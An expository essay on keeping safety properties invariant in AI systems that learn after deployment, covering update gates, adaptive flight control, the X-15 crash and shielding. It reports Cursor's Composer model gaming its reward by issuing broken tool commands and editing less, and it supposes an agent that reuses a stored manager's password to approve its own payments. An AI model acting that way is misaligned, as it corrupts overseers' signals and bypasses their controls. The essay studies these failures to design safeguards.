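# Safety properties as invariants for AI systems that keep learning after deployment

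## What an invariant is and what changes when a deployed system learns

An invariant is a property a system has at the start and keeps through every change its rules permit. Programmers have long used invariants to reason about ordinary software. For example, if a banking program checks each withdrawal against the balance before carrying it out, a proof can show that no balance ever falls below zero, whatever the order of deposits and withdrawals. Such a guarantee would be valuable for an artificial intelligence (AI) system that keeps learning after its release, because nobody can test in advance every version it will become.

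Most safety testing assumes that a model has only one version. A developer trains the model, tests it, fixes its weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) and releases it. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues called the assumption behind this practice "temporal and user invariance", meaning that the same input gives the same probability distribution of outputs for every user and at every date. That assumption no longer holds under continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after release and its behaviour changes as a result. An invariant would restore part of the assumption by keeping one stated property of the behaviour fixed while allowing the behaviour to change in other ways.

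Little research on safety in systems that keep learning uses the term "invariant". In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) found plenty of work on conventional programs, where invariants are a standard tool for proving software correct. For self-modifying systems, Bukatin found studies by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, and one little-cited paper from 1995. Much of the relevant work uses other terms and comes from flight control, neural network verification and medical device regulation.

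### State, update and update rule

The state of a system is everything in it that can change and affect its later behaviour. For a modern AI agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or a payment interface, the state is much more than the weights. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of several hundred papers, write the agent at step *t* as a list of four parts:

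A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

Here Θ stands for the model's parameters, M for memory and context, T for tools and skills, and W for the workflow that routes tasks between models. Everything else, including users, web pages and other companies' computers, belongs to the environment.

An update is one change to the state, such as a training step, a new message in the conversation, or a note that the agent writes to a file. The update rule is the procedure that turns experience into the next state. Pacchiardi and colleagues write the system's output distribution as p(· | z, x), where *z* is the current state and *x* is the input. In a frozen system *z* never changes, so the distribution depends only on the input. In a learning system the same question can get a different answer next week even if nobody has released a new version.

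Chen and colleagues break the update rule into stages to show where a safeguard could act. The agent carries out a task and leaves a trace of what it did, which then receives feedback. A proposal mechanism turns the trace and feedback into candidate updates, a selection step picks one or none, and a final operator commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice. Selection depends on a score for how useful the candidate looks and a condition for whether the system has authority to adopt it. A gate is a check on that condition. Chen and colleagues insist on keeping the score and the condition separate, because a candidate's usefulness on one task is no evidence that wider reuse is safe. They also caution that passing the gate means only that a candidate complies with the controls written into it by that date, which may omit things that users care about.

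### The induction argument

Call the starting state z₀ and the property P. To prove that P is an invariant, one shows two things:

1. P holds in z₀.
2. If P holds in a state z, then P also holds in the state that follows z, for every permitted update.

It follows that P holds in every state the system can reach. If it did not, some update would be the first to break P. But P held just before that update, so by the second condition it must also hold just after, which is a contradiction. The argument holds for any number of updates and does not depend on predicting what the system will learn.

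The hard part of the definition to satisfy is "every permitted update". For a system that learns from conversation, the permitted updates include every message a user can type, and no one can list them all. One solution is to narrow the set of permitted updates with a gate that blocks any update that would break P. The other is to choose a P that the updates cannot affect because a component outside the learner enforces it.

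A property that has held so far may not be an invariant. A system may go through ten thousand updates without violating the property, but that record doesn't show what a new kind of update would do. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that one run ending in bad behaviour proves such behaviour is possible, while any number of good runs are compatible with a rare sequence of inputs that leads to it. Good runs are statistical evidence, but they cannot establish the second condition of the proof.

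Suppose an agent buys supplies for a small firm. It keeps notes on suppliers, and its maker retrains it every week on the firm's corrections. The firm wants no payment above 500 euros to go out without a manager's approval, and it wants the agent to be careful with money.

The firm can secure the first of these without knowing how the agent works internally. Its payment system checks each request and declines any over 500 euros that lacks an approval. The agent may learn that managers are slow to answer, or that one supplier gives a discount on large orders, but the payment system will apply the same check to its next request for 800 euros.

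Let P be "no payment above 500 euros has gone out without approval". P can be true in a state where somebody has just raised the limit in the payment system to 5,000, but the next payment can then break it. So P alone does not satisfy the second condition, even if it is true on every day of the firm's existence. The usual remedy is to prove the stronger property that P holds, the limit is 500, and the agent cannot change the limit or issue an approval. This property implies P, and it carries over from each state to the next provided that the people with access to the settings don't change them.

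The last clause is the most likely to fail. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that a system's state can include particular facts, such as a memorised key to another program, which no general description of its character would reveal. If the purchasing agent finds a manager's password in an old e-mail and stores it, the agent can issue approvals itself, and the proof fails at that point. A firm that wants the invariant to hold must therefore require approval through something a stored password cannot access, such as a manager's own device.

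P may also not match what the firm meant. An agent could buy 1,200 euros' worth of chairs in three payments of 400 without breaching the rule. Bukatin puts this kind of mismatch, in which the formal statement doesn't capture reality faithfully enough, first among the reasons proofs fall short of full safety. A cap on the total paid to one supplier in a week would close this gap but leave others open.

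This procedure does not work for "the agent is careful with money." No component can check that property when the agent makes a payment, because nobody has defined which payments are careless. Nobody can derive from the weekly retraining rule how retraining will affect the agent's thrift, either. If the firm's staff mostly correct the agent for being slow, retraining may well make it faster and more wasteful without breaking any written rule.

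### Three strengths of claim

Claims about carefulness are still possible, but they are weaker. Much confusion about safety guarantees comes from treating claims of different strengths as equivalent.

The strongest kind of claim is that something is true in every case. The payment limit is an example because, given its assumptions, it has no exceptions, however strange the request or hostile the person making it. Such claims usually concern something narrow that a machine can check, such as an amount, a speed or a permission.

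A weaker kind of invariant holds on average, over a stated distribution of cases and with stated confidence. Suppose the firm defines a careless purchase as one that costs over 10% more than the cheapest equivalent offer. It draws 300 requests at random from last year's records, gives them to the agent and finds no careless purchases. If the true rate were 1% or more, the chance of finding none would be at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The firm may then say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. But this result applies only to last year's requests and the version of the agent that was tested. An update creates a new version, and the requests may also change, partly because of the agent. Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that a system's outputs shape the inputs it gets next, as when suppliers notice what the agent tends to buy and alter their offers.

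The weakest kind reports a disposition measured on test prompts. A laboratory writes a set of harmful requests, gives them to a model and publishes the refusal rate, the share that the model declines. The people who write the prompts usually choose ones that seem sensible to them, and don't claim that these represent what users will ask. Pacchiardi and colleagues call such tendencies propensities, and include honesty and patterns of refusal among them. They work with these traits because a system's full state is too large, and differs too much from one system to another, to evaluate directly. They accept that no profile of traits can fully predict what a model will do.

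Any of the three can serve as P. For example, a state either has or lacks the property "The refusal rate on this set of prompts is at least 98.5%", and one can ask whether updates preserve it. A proof that they do would still apply only to those prompts, because induction extends a claim over time without strengthening it. Bukatin, who has broad social goals in mind, expects that many desirable invariants will hold only approximately and that people will have to refine them as they go. This may be right for goals that broad, but an approximate invariant also requires deciding what the approximation is measured from.

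### The predecessor and the reference version

Suppose a model refuses 99% of a set of harmful requests when its developer evaluates it for release. This is the reference version. The model keeps learning after release, and a gate checks every update. The developer allows a small drop in the refusal rate, say 0.5 percentage points, because a gate with no tolerance would block nearly every update.

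If the gate compares each version with its predecessor, the second version can have a refusal rate of 98.5%, the third 98%, and so on. After 60 passing updates, the rate can be 99 − 60 × 0.5 = 69%. If the gate instead compares each version with the reference version, the rate is at least 98.5% after any number of passing updates. In general, with starting rate r₀ and tolerance ε, the first gate guarantees only that the rate after *n* updates is at least r₀ − nε, while the second guarantees at least r₀ − ε.

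Both gates run the same test and allow the same loss, but they check different things. "At least 98.5%" is a property of a single state, so a gate that rejects every candidate below that level guarantees the second condition of the induction. "Within half a point of the version before" is a relation between two consecutive states, and it can hold at every step without keeping the result above any fixed minimum over the whole series.

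A fall to 69% is the worst case, in which every update loses the full half point. If each update instead moved the rate up or down by half a point at random, most of the moves would cancel, and the typical net change after 60 updates would be about four points. Whether real changes cancel depends on what causes them. A training signal that slightly rewards compliance will do so in every cycle, so the losses will add up.

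Bukatin conjectures that invariants are easier to maintain when changes are gradual, because a small difference from the current version is easier to reason about than a large one. This is surely true for a single step, but a predecessor gate lets small changes through, and they can accumulate over many steps. Bukatin suggests in passing that some instances of older generations could keep running unchanged, for diversity. These would also serve well as reference versions.

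A limit set against the reference version also has weaknesses. It restricts how far the overall refusal rate can fall but ignores which requests get through. A later version may refuse 985 requests out of 1,000 where the original refused 990, and the 15 it allows may be more dangerous than the original ten. Measurement error can also exceed the tolerance. With 200 randomly chosen prompts and a 99% refusal rate, the sampling error is about 0.7 points, more than the half-point drop the gate is supposed to detect. Developers will sometimes reasonably want to adopt a new reference version after a fresh evaluation, but each change allows another half-point drop, and changing the reference after every update recreates the predecessor gate.

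### Three levels of learning after release

How many updates a system goes through and how long they last depend on where the learning takes place. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish three levels.

At the first level, the system learns in context. Text accumulates during a session and changes the system's responses, while the weights stay fixed. The state resets when the session ends, so an invariant only has to hold through the updates in one session, though a long session may run to hundreds of turns.

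The second level adds an external store, which the system writes to and reads from in later sessions. Examples are a chatbot's memory, a file of instructions that a coding agent edits for itself, and a library of reusable skills. The weights are again fixed, but the updates now persist. People can often read the store's contents and delete entries, which is an advantage over weights. However, an entry can change its role, a difficulty that Chen and colleagues emphasise. For example, a purchasing agent might store a supplier's remark that its orders need no approval. The remark is harmless as a note about that supplier, but if the agent retrieves the same text a month later as a standing instruction, it changes what the agent tries to do.

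At the third level, experience changes the system's parameters. Pacchiardi and colleagues also include changes to the agent's architecture at this level. When a developer maintains one central model, a single update to it reaches every user and can change behavior on inputs very different from the examples that caused it. One known effect is the loss of older skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

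The levels can combine, as they do in the purchasing agent with its notes and weekly retraining. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude both new versions released by the developer and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) that a user starts deliberately. These are separate events that somebody can evaluate before they take effect, whereas the concern here is adaptation that runs by itself.

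### What learns after release in late 2026

Practically every chatbot and agent on the market learns in context. External stores are also widely used, and companies have commercial reasons to extend them. Anthropic's May 2026 announcement, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, describes a feature called "dreaming" that lets agents carry lessons from one session to the next. Harvey, which uses these agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. *Kore.ai launches Autoloop to keep tuning enterprise AI agents* (Riley, October 2026) reports on another product, designed to keep adjusting business agents after they go live.

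The third level is much rarer. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues described the parameters of deployed language models as largely static. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that developers generally use customer feedback in a separate phase that ends with an evaluation and a new release. Customers can also tune some models themselves. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the usual method adds small trainable layers to a frozen base model. Neither practice is continual learning as Pacchiardi and colleagues use the term.

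The clearest exception is Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor uses these reactions to retrain the model through reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a reward. In the paper's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns on average 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25, so the model earns the most by showing suggestions only when *p* exceeds 0.25. The method requires data from the model being improved, so Cursor has to release each new version to collect data for the next. One round took between one and a half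 and two hours, and Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company had extended the approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

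Before it does, it has to pass a gate. Cursor runs its evaluation suites to catch significant regressions, and the stated worry is that the new version might be worse than the previous one. Robinson (2026) explains in *Recursive Model Improvement* that CursorBench, the suite Jackson and colleagues name, consists of private engineering tasks taken mostly from Cursor's own code. As described, this is a predecessor gate that protects programming skill. At one update every five hours, the 60 updates in the example above would take twelve and a half days. This calculation concerns what a gate of this form could let through and is not evidence that Composer's refusals have weakened.

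However, there is evidence that updates driven by one reward can keep pushing a model in the same direction. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Over successive versions, the model asked more clarifying questions and made fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive never reversed and that, without intervention, editing would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward. In another case, Cursor discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command to a tool. The model came to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty, so Cursor began to count those examples as failures. Jackson and colleagues are optimistic about such episodes, arguing that real users notice when a model cheats and that each attempt therefore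 serves as a bug report. This argument works well for faults that annoy programmers, but much less well for a property such as refusing harmful requests, because a user who benefits from the fault has no reason to complain.

Other developers can now build the same loop. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version for code completion, in which the last step before deployment is to test whether users accept the new model's suggestions more often than the original's. The original is a better baseline than the latest predecessor, but the test measures only acceptance. Cursor has also used its usage data in a more conventional way. Its *Grok 4.5* presents a model that Cursor and SpaceXAI trained jointly on material including trillions of tokens of developers' interactions with agents. In that case, the data from deployment went into a named release,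 so evaluators have a specific version to test.

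## Flight controllers that learn in the air

An adaptive flight controller changes its own settings many times a second while the aircraft flies, so nobody can test the new settings before they take effect. Any safety guarantee therefore has to cover the learning process itself. Engineers first flew such controllers in the late 1950s, and since about 1970 they have tried to prove them safe.

A flight controller compares the rotation the pilot has asked for with the rotation the sensors measure, and moves the control surfaces in proportion to the difference. The constant of proportion is called the gain. If the gain is too low, the aircraft responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, each correction overshoots by more than the last because the surfaces take time to move. The right gain depends on altitude and speed, since a small deflection turns an aircraft sharply when it is flying low and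 fast but does almost nothing near the edge of space. A conventional controller uses a fixed gain or a schedule that engineers work out beforehand, whereas an adaptive controller finds the gain in flight.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew 199 times between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive controller, the MH-96, on 65 flights. It was meant to give the pilot an "invariant" response, the same at every speed and height. According to Thompson and Welsh's *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, the electronics measured oscillation at the frequency where the control loop begins to shake when the gain is too high. The controller raised the gain when the oscillation was small and lowered it when the oscillation exceeded a preset level. This was meant to keep the gain just below the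 critical value, beyond which the loop becomes unstable.

The controller measured the critical value only indirectly, and other signals could corrupt that measurement. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's movements contain some of the monitored frequency, which pushed the gain too low. Very large signals saturated the electronics and masked the oscillation, which made the gain climb too high. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) records two flights on which saturation briefly left the pilot without roll control. It also records that pilots found the aircraft much better than the fixed-gain X-15s outside the atmosphere and during re-entry.

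On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft toward a target altitude of 250,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight to the second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in a wing-tip pod began to arc, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft. The noise drove the gain down. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, where the aircraft handled acceptably even at minimum gain, but higher up it steered with small rockets, which the MH-96 switched on and off according to the gain. The rockets stayed off for most of the flight outside the atmosphere, and no indicator showed this to Adams. He changed to a separate manual control, apparently misread an instrument that had two display modes, and turned the aircraft until it was flying sideways, and it went into a spin.

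During the spin, large commands and fast rotation masked the signals that normally lowered the gain, so the gain rose to its maximum. The aircraft came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet and dived into denser air, where the safe gain was far lower. Large commands still kept the controller from reducing the gain. The tail surfaces, which controlled both pitch and roll, began to swing back and forth at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, leaving Adams without effective control of either. Seventeen seconds later the aircraft broke up, and Adams died.

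How much to blame the adaptive controller is a matter of judgement. Barshi and colleagues give much weight to the untested experiment and to ground controllers, who kept telling Adams that the flight looked good. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of malfunction. But they also conclude that the controller's oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that switching the MH-96 off would probably have prevented it. Thompson and Welsh accept that other design choices contributed, but hold that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved", because in theory it was supposed to work regardless of them. For the purposes of a guarantee they are surely right, because the controller functioned as designed and its design did not cover this combination of conditions.

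*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. According to NASA (2015), Orr concluded that a pencil-and-paper technique for predicting oscillation, already available in the 1960s, exposes the fault, while designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it.

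### A proof for a controller that learns

Nobody had proved that the MH-96's gain would stay in a safe range. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes how research after 1970 turned from performance towards provable stability. The core of the stability argument can be shown with a plant (the system being controlled) that has a single variable.

Let *x* be the aircraft's deviation from the rotation the pilot wants, and *u* the correction. Left alone, the deviation grows or shrinks at a rate *a* that the designer does not know:

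x' = ax + u

The prime marks a rate of change over time. The controller applies *u* = −*kx*, where *k* is the gain, so x' = (a − k)x. The deviation dies away if *k* is greater than *a*. Since *a* is unknown, the controller has to learn a sufficient gain, and a simple rule is to raise it whenever there is any deviation:

k' = gx²

Here *g* is a positive learning rate. Now choose any constant k* greater than *a* and define

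V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

V is never negative, and it grows with the deviation and with the distance of the gain from k*. Its rate of change is

V' = x·x' + (k − k*)·k'/g = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = (a − k*)x²

The terms in *k* cancel. Because k* exceeds *a*, the result is never positive, so V never rises above its starting value V₀. Therefore |*x*| never exceeds √(2V₀), and *k* stays within √(2gV₀) of k*. A quantity like V is called a Lyapunov function, after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. The statement "V is at most V₀" is an invariant in the same sense as in the induction argument, but with continuous time instead of separate updates. The controller doesn't need the value of *a* or k*, and k* appears only in the proof.

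The argument also shows that the deviation *x* goes to zero over time. The gain can only rise, but it is bounded, so it must level off, and it can do that only if *x* goes to zero.

The deviation can grow before it shrinks. With a = 1, g = 1, a starting deviation of 1 and a starting gain of 0, the deviation first grows to 1.41 because the gain is still too small, then falls to zero as the gain levels off at 2.41. The guarantee therefore does not protect an airframe that breaks at a deviation of 1.2. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) reports a similar phase in tests of Learn-to-Fly, a system that models an aircraft's behaviour during flight. Engineers used the flaps to remove a remotely piloted aircraft's natural stability in roll. This caused large oscillations at first, which died down as the system updated its control laws with better models.

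### Parameter drift

The proof assumes that nothing else acts on *x*. With a steady push *d*, such as a misaligned engine might cause, the equation becomes x' = (a − k)x + d. The deviation then settles near d/(k − a) instead of zero. The learning rule raises *k* whenever there is any deviation, so *k* keeps rising for as long as the push lasts, roughly as the cube root of 3gd²t. Engineers call this parameter drift. In the proof, V' gains a term *xd*, which can outweigh the negative term when *x* is small.

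In this idealized plant, a higher gain leaves a smaller deviation, so the drift looks like an improvement. Real actuators, however, lag behind their commands. Suppose the correction passes through two stages that the designer left out of the model, each with a lag of 0.1 seconds. The standard stability test for linear systems then gives an upper limit on the gain of 16.2 when a = 1. With g = 1 and d = 1, the gain reaches that limit in about 20 minutes, by which time the deviation has fallen to about 0.07. The loop then starts to oscillate, which increases x² and makes the rule raise the gain even faster. A monitor that tracked only the deviation would have shown steady improvement until the oscillation began.

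*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that the adaptive algorithms of the day shared this weakness. The paper identified two operators with "infinite gain" in the equations, meaning that a bounded input can produce an unbounded output. The rule k' = gx² is a simple example, since even a tiny constant *x* makes *k* grow without limit.

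In their best-known counterexample, the designer models the plant as one slow lag, but the real plant also has a pair of fast ones. At a frequency of 16.1 radians per second, the lags together delay the response by half a cycle, so corrections push the wrong way. A command that oscillates at this frequency, or a steady command combined with a small oscillating disturbance, can drive the learned gains up until the loop is unstable. The stability theorems were correct, but they assumed that the designer knew the plant's structure, which is never quite true of an aircraft. When Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) published the work in a journal under the same title, an editor's note described years of discussion among specialists and introduced a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

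### Repairs and their costs

One repair is a dead zone, which stops the learning whenever the deviation is below a threshold. In the example above, a threshold of 0.1 stops the gain at 11, safely under 16.2. The dead zone leaves a permanent error of up to 0.1, and the designer has to know how strong the disturbance can be. If *d* is 2 instead of 1, the gain keeps growing until it reaches 21, and the loop becomes unstable well before that.

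Projection instead confines the learned parameters to a range fixed in advance, an idea since applied to the weights of neural networks. A ceiling of 12 on the gain would prevent this instability however long the disturbance lasted. But the designer must be sure that the range contains an adequate gain. If a damaged aircraft needs a gain above the ceiling, the controller cannot supply it, and severe damage is one of the main reasons to use an adaptive controller. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth form of projection gives robustness to unmodelled dynamics without the earlier restrictions on the plant's initial state. Their result covers linear plants whose full state can be measured, which is a demanding condition for a flexible airframe.

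With leakage, the gain decays slowly unless deviations keep it up: k' = gx² − σk, where σ is the rate of decay. For σ = 0.01, the gain in the example settles at about 5.3. But leakage also makes the controller forget what it learned. When the disturbance ends, the gain falls to *a*. The deviation then settles at 0.1 even without a disturbance, whereas the original rule would have brought it to zero.

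All these repairs replace "the deviation goes to zero" with "the deviation and the gain stay within certain bounds". The bounds depend on numbers an engineer has to supply.

Saturation, the problem on the X-15, needs a separate remedy. When a control surface reaches its limit, no gain can remove some of the error, and a controller that learns from that part will learn the wrong thing. Dydek and colleagues calculated this part from the known limits and subtracted it before the learning step. They then simulated the 1967 flight. With a reconstructed MH-96, the aircraft drifted off its heading and spun, but with the new controller it recovered and completed the manoeuvre. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with such a controller.

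This is a stronger conclusion than the simulation supports. Dydek and colleagues represented the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, which is the kind of uncertainty they had designed the new controller to handle. In the flight records that Thompson and Welsh present, however, noise lowered the gains, and the lower gains disabled the steering rockets. The simulation makes it plausible that a modern design would cope with saturation, but it has little bearing on whether the design would cope with a fault missing from its equations.

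NASA chose a more modest design for its Space Launch System rocket. According to NASA, a fixed-gain controller provides the basic control, and an adaptive element makes it more responsive when errors are excessive and less responsive when unwanted oscillation appears. Engineers kept the adaptive element simple enough to analyse with classical stability margins. In 2013 they tested it on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories that imitated the rocket's flight.

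### A neural network in an F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project tested a neural network that learned during flight. The test aircraft was a modified F-15 with canards, small extra wings near the nose. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft would respond like a reference model, and the network's output corrected the remaining errors. The network adjusted its weights without any information about what had gone wrong.

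Engineers simulated two kinds of failure. In one, they made the aircraft less stable by altering the feedback to the canards. In the other, they froze one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that provide most of the control in pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced only half the usual pitching force and also made the aircraft roll.

The network ran on a research computer with no duplicate, so the engineers did not rely on it to work correctly. Their protection required no theory of what the network had learned. A limiter kept the network's commands within a slowly shifting window. If a command stayed at the edge of the window for too long, the system disengaged the network and went back to the conventional controller.

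The flights gave mixed results. Adaptation improved the stability margins with the destabilizing failure. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, by Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, reports on the frozen stabilator, which pilots tested by flying in formation with and without the network. The network generally improved the pitch response but introduced a tendency to pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses fall out of step and amplify each other. In a summary of the programme, Bosworth reported that the weights had moved in the right direction, that turbulence and sensor noise had not harmed the learning, and that the only safety disengagements had followed very aggressive pilot inputs. Bosworth attributed the oscillation to an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's.

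That explanation also points to a gap in the Lyapunov argument, which assumes one learner and a plant whose properties stay fixed. A pilot also learns, and adjusts to the controller while the controller adjusts to the aircraft. Two learners that are each stable with a fixed partner may not be stable together.

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center developed a runtime monitor for the network's confidence. It treated the weights as uncertain and continually calculated a variance for the network's output, which served as an error bar. In simulations, the error bar widened when a failure struck and narrowed as the network adapted, so one that stayed wide was a warning that the learning had not settled. A narrow error bar is weaker evidence, because it shows that recent data have constrained the weights but doesn't predict how a pilot will react to the result. The frozen-stabilator flights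 ran into difficulty with the pilot's reaction.

### What regulators accept

Aviation regulators have so far mostly avoided the problem by requiring the learning to stop. A concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) gives guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications, which assist people, and Level 2 applications, in which people and machines work as a team. The guidance covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze for approval, and excludes learning in operation.

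EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets the terms for binding rules and makes that paper their starting point. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, and EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning and generative AI. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) adds that a second proposal, planned for 2026, is to apply the general framework to the rules for particular parts of aviation. The learning categories in the framework describe how a model learns, not when. A network trained by a permitted method would still fall outside the guidance if, like the one in the F-15, it kept changing its weights in the air.

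## Rules enforced outside the learner, from driving to AI agents

The limiter on NASA's F-15 protected the aircraft whatever the network had learned, and the same method works more generally. A designer writes down a rule, works out in advance which actions could lead to a breach, and puts a small program between the learner and the world to block them. The learner can then change in any way without invalidating the safety proof, because the proof concerns only that program.

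### Shielding

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call this program a shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They designed it for reinforcement learning, where an agent normally learns that an action is bad by trying it, so a penalty for crashing teaches the agent only after it has crashed.

The paper's running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes an inflow valve and tries to save energy. Water leaves at up to 1 litre per second, and enters at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear.

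The designer starts by writing these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and X means "at the next moment". The limits on the water become G(level > 0) and G(level < 100). Half of the valve rule becomes

G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

Under this rule, if the valve is open now and closed a second later, it must stay closed for two more seconds. A single reading of the tank can't reveal a breach, because a breach depends on the order of events. A program can still check the rule by recording when the valve last moved.

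The shield also needs a model of the environment, but only one as detailed as the rules require. For the tank, the possible flows are enough. The model leaves out how much energy the heater uses at each level, which is what the agent has to learn. The model can be imprecise as long as it allows for everything the real tank can do.

A program then combines the rules and the model into a game with 602 states. The agent picks the valve setting, and the environment picks the flows, including the worst ones. The program starts with all the states that breach no rule. It deletes any state in which every available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until there are no more to delete. The remaining states form the "winning region", from which the agent can obey the rules indefinitely, whatever the environment does.

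This calculation lets the shield block actions that could cause a violation later. A tank holding 95 litres is within its limits, but if the valve opens at that level, it has to stay open for three seconds. Up to 6 litres may flow in, and the tank may overflow. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening above 93 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, since up to 3 litres can drain away before a closed valve may open again.

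When the agent runs, the shield allows an action only if it leads to another state in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. It can act before the agent chooses, by providing a list of safe actions, or afterward, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one.

The proof is the induction argument, with "the system is in the winning region" as the property P. The system starts in the region. Every state in the region has at least one action that keeps the system there, and the filter permits only such actions, so the system never leaves. This argument doesn't depend on how the agent chooses actions, so it holds even for an agent trained to flood the building. Further training can change which permitted actions the agent prefers, but it can't make the filter permit others.

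In a simulated driving task, Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield in two seconds. The car with the shield never crashed, while the car without one was still crashing at the end of training. In most of their tests, the shielded agents also learned faster.

An agent can come to depend on its shield, however. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, the designer may either punish the agent or credit it with the reward the replacement earned. An agent that receives the reward has no reason to avoid unsafe actions and may propose them routinely. Punishment discourages them but isn't guaranteed to eliminate them. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that a shield of this kind has to stay on after training. A shielded agent's clean record is therefore weak evidence of how the agent would behave alone.

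### Fallback controllers and the braking rule

A shield of this type needs a model with a finite number of states, which suits a valve better than a moving car. An older design called Simplex, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, relies on a backup controller instead. The main controller is complex and performs well, but nobody has verified it. The backup is simple, and engineers have proved, often using a Lyapunov function, that it keeps the system safe when it starts in any state within a known region.

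A switch lets the main controller run for another cycle if the backup could still recover afterward. Otherwise, it hands control to the backup. The F-15's limiter, by contrast, did not calculate whether recovery was still possible. The proof covers only the backup and the switch, so the main controller could be a neural network that retrains every night.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle illustrates that calculation. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses this example to explain proofs about cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machines. Let *D* be the distance to the obstacle and *v* the car's speed. The car can brake at a rate *B* or accelerate at a rate *A*, and its controller makes a new choice at least every *T* seconds. Stopping takes a distance of v²/(2B), so braking still works as a fallback as long as *D* is greater than that.

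Before the car may accelerate, the controller has to check that this will still be true at the end of the cycle. During the cycle the car covers vT + AT²/2, and its speed rises to v + AT. The condition is therefore

D > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B)

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), brakes at 5 m/s², accelerates at 2 m/s² and has a control cycle of 0.1 seconds. It covers 2.01 metres in one cycle of acceleration and ends at 20.2 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes another 20.2²/10 = 40.80 metres, so the car may accelerate only if the obstacle is more than about 42.8 metres away.

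When the obstacle is 43 metres away, a learner may choose to accelerate. A tenth of a second later the obstacle is 40.99 metres away, and accelerating again would require 43.6 metres, so the only permitted action is to brake. The car stops 19 centimetres short of the obstacle, whether or not the learner had a good reason to accelerate.

Fulton and Platzer write the controller and the equations of motion in a single logic and prove the result with the theorem prover KeYmaera X. The proof covers every speed, distance and sequence of choices. The tool ModelPlex then turns the proved statement into a control monitor, an arithmetic check on each proposed action, and proves the check correct. Fulton and Platzer consider Alshiekh and colleagues' logic concise for discrete rules but unable to express continuous motion of this kind.

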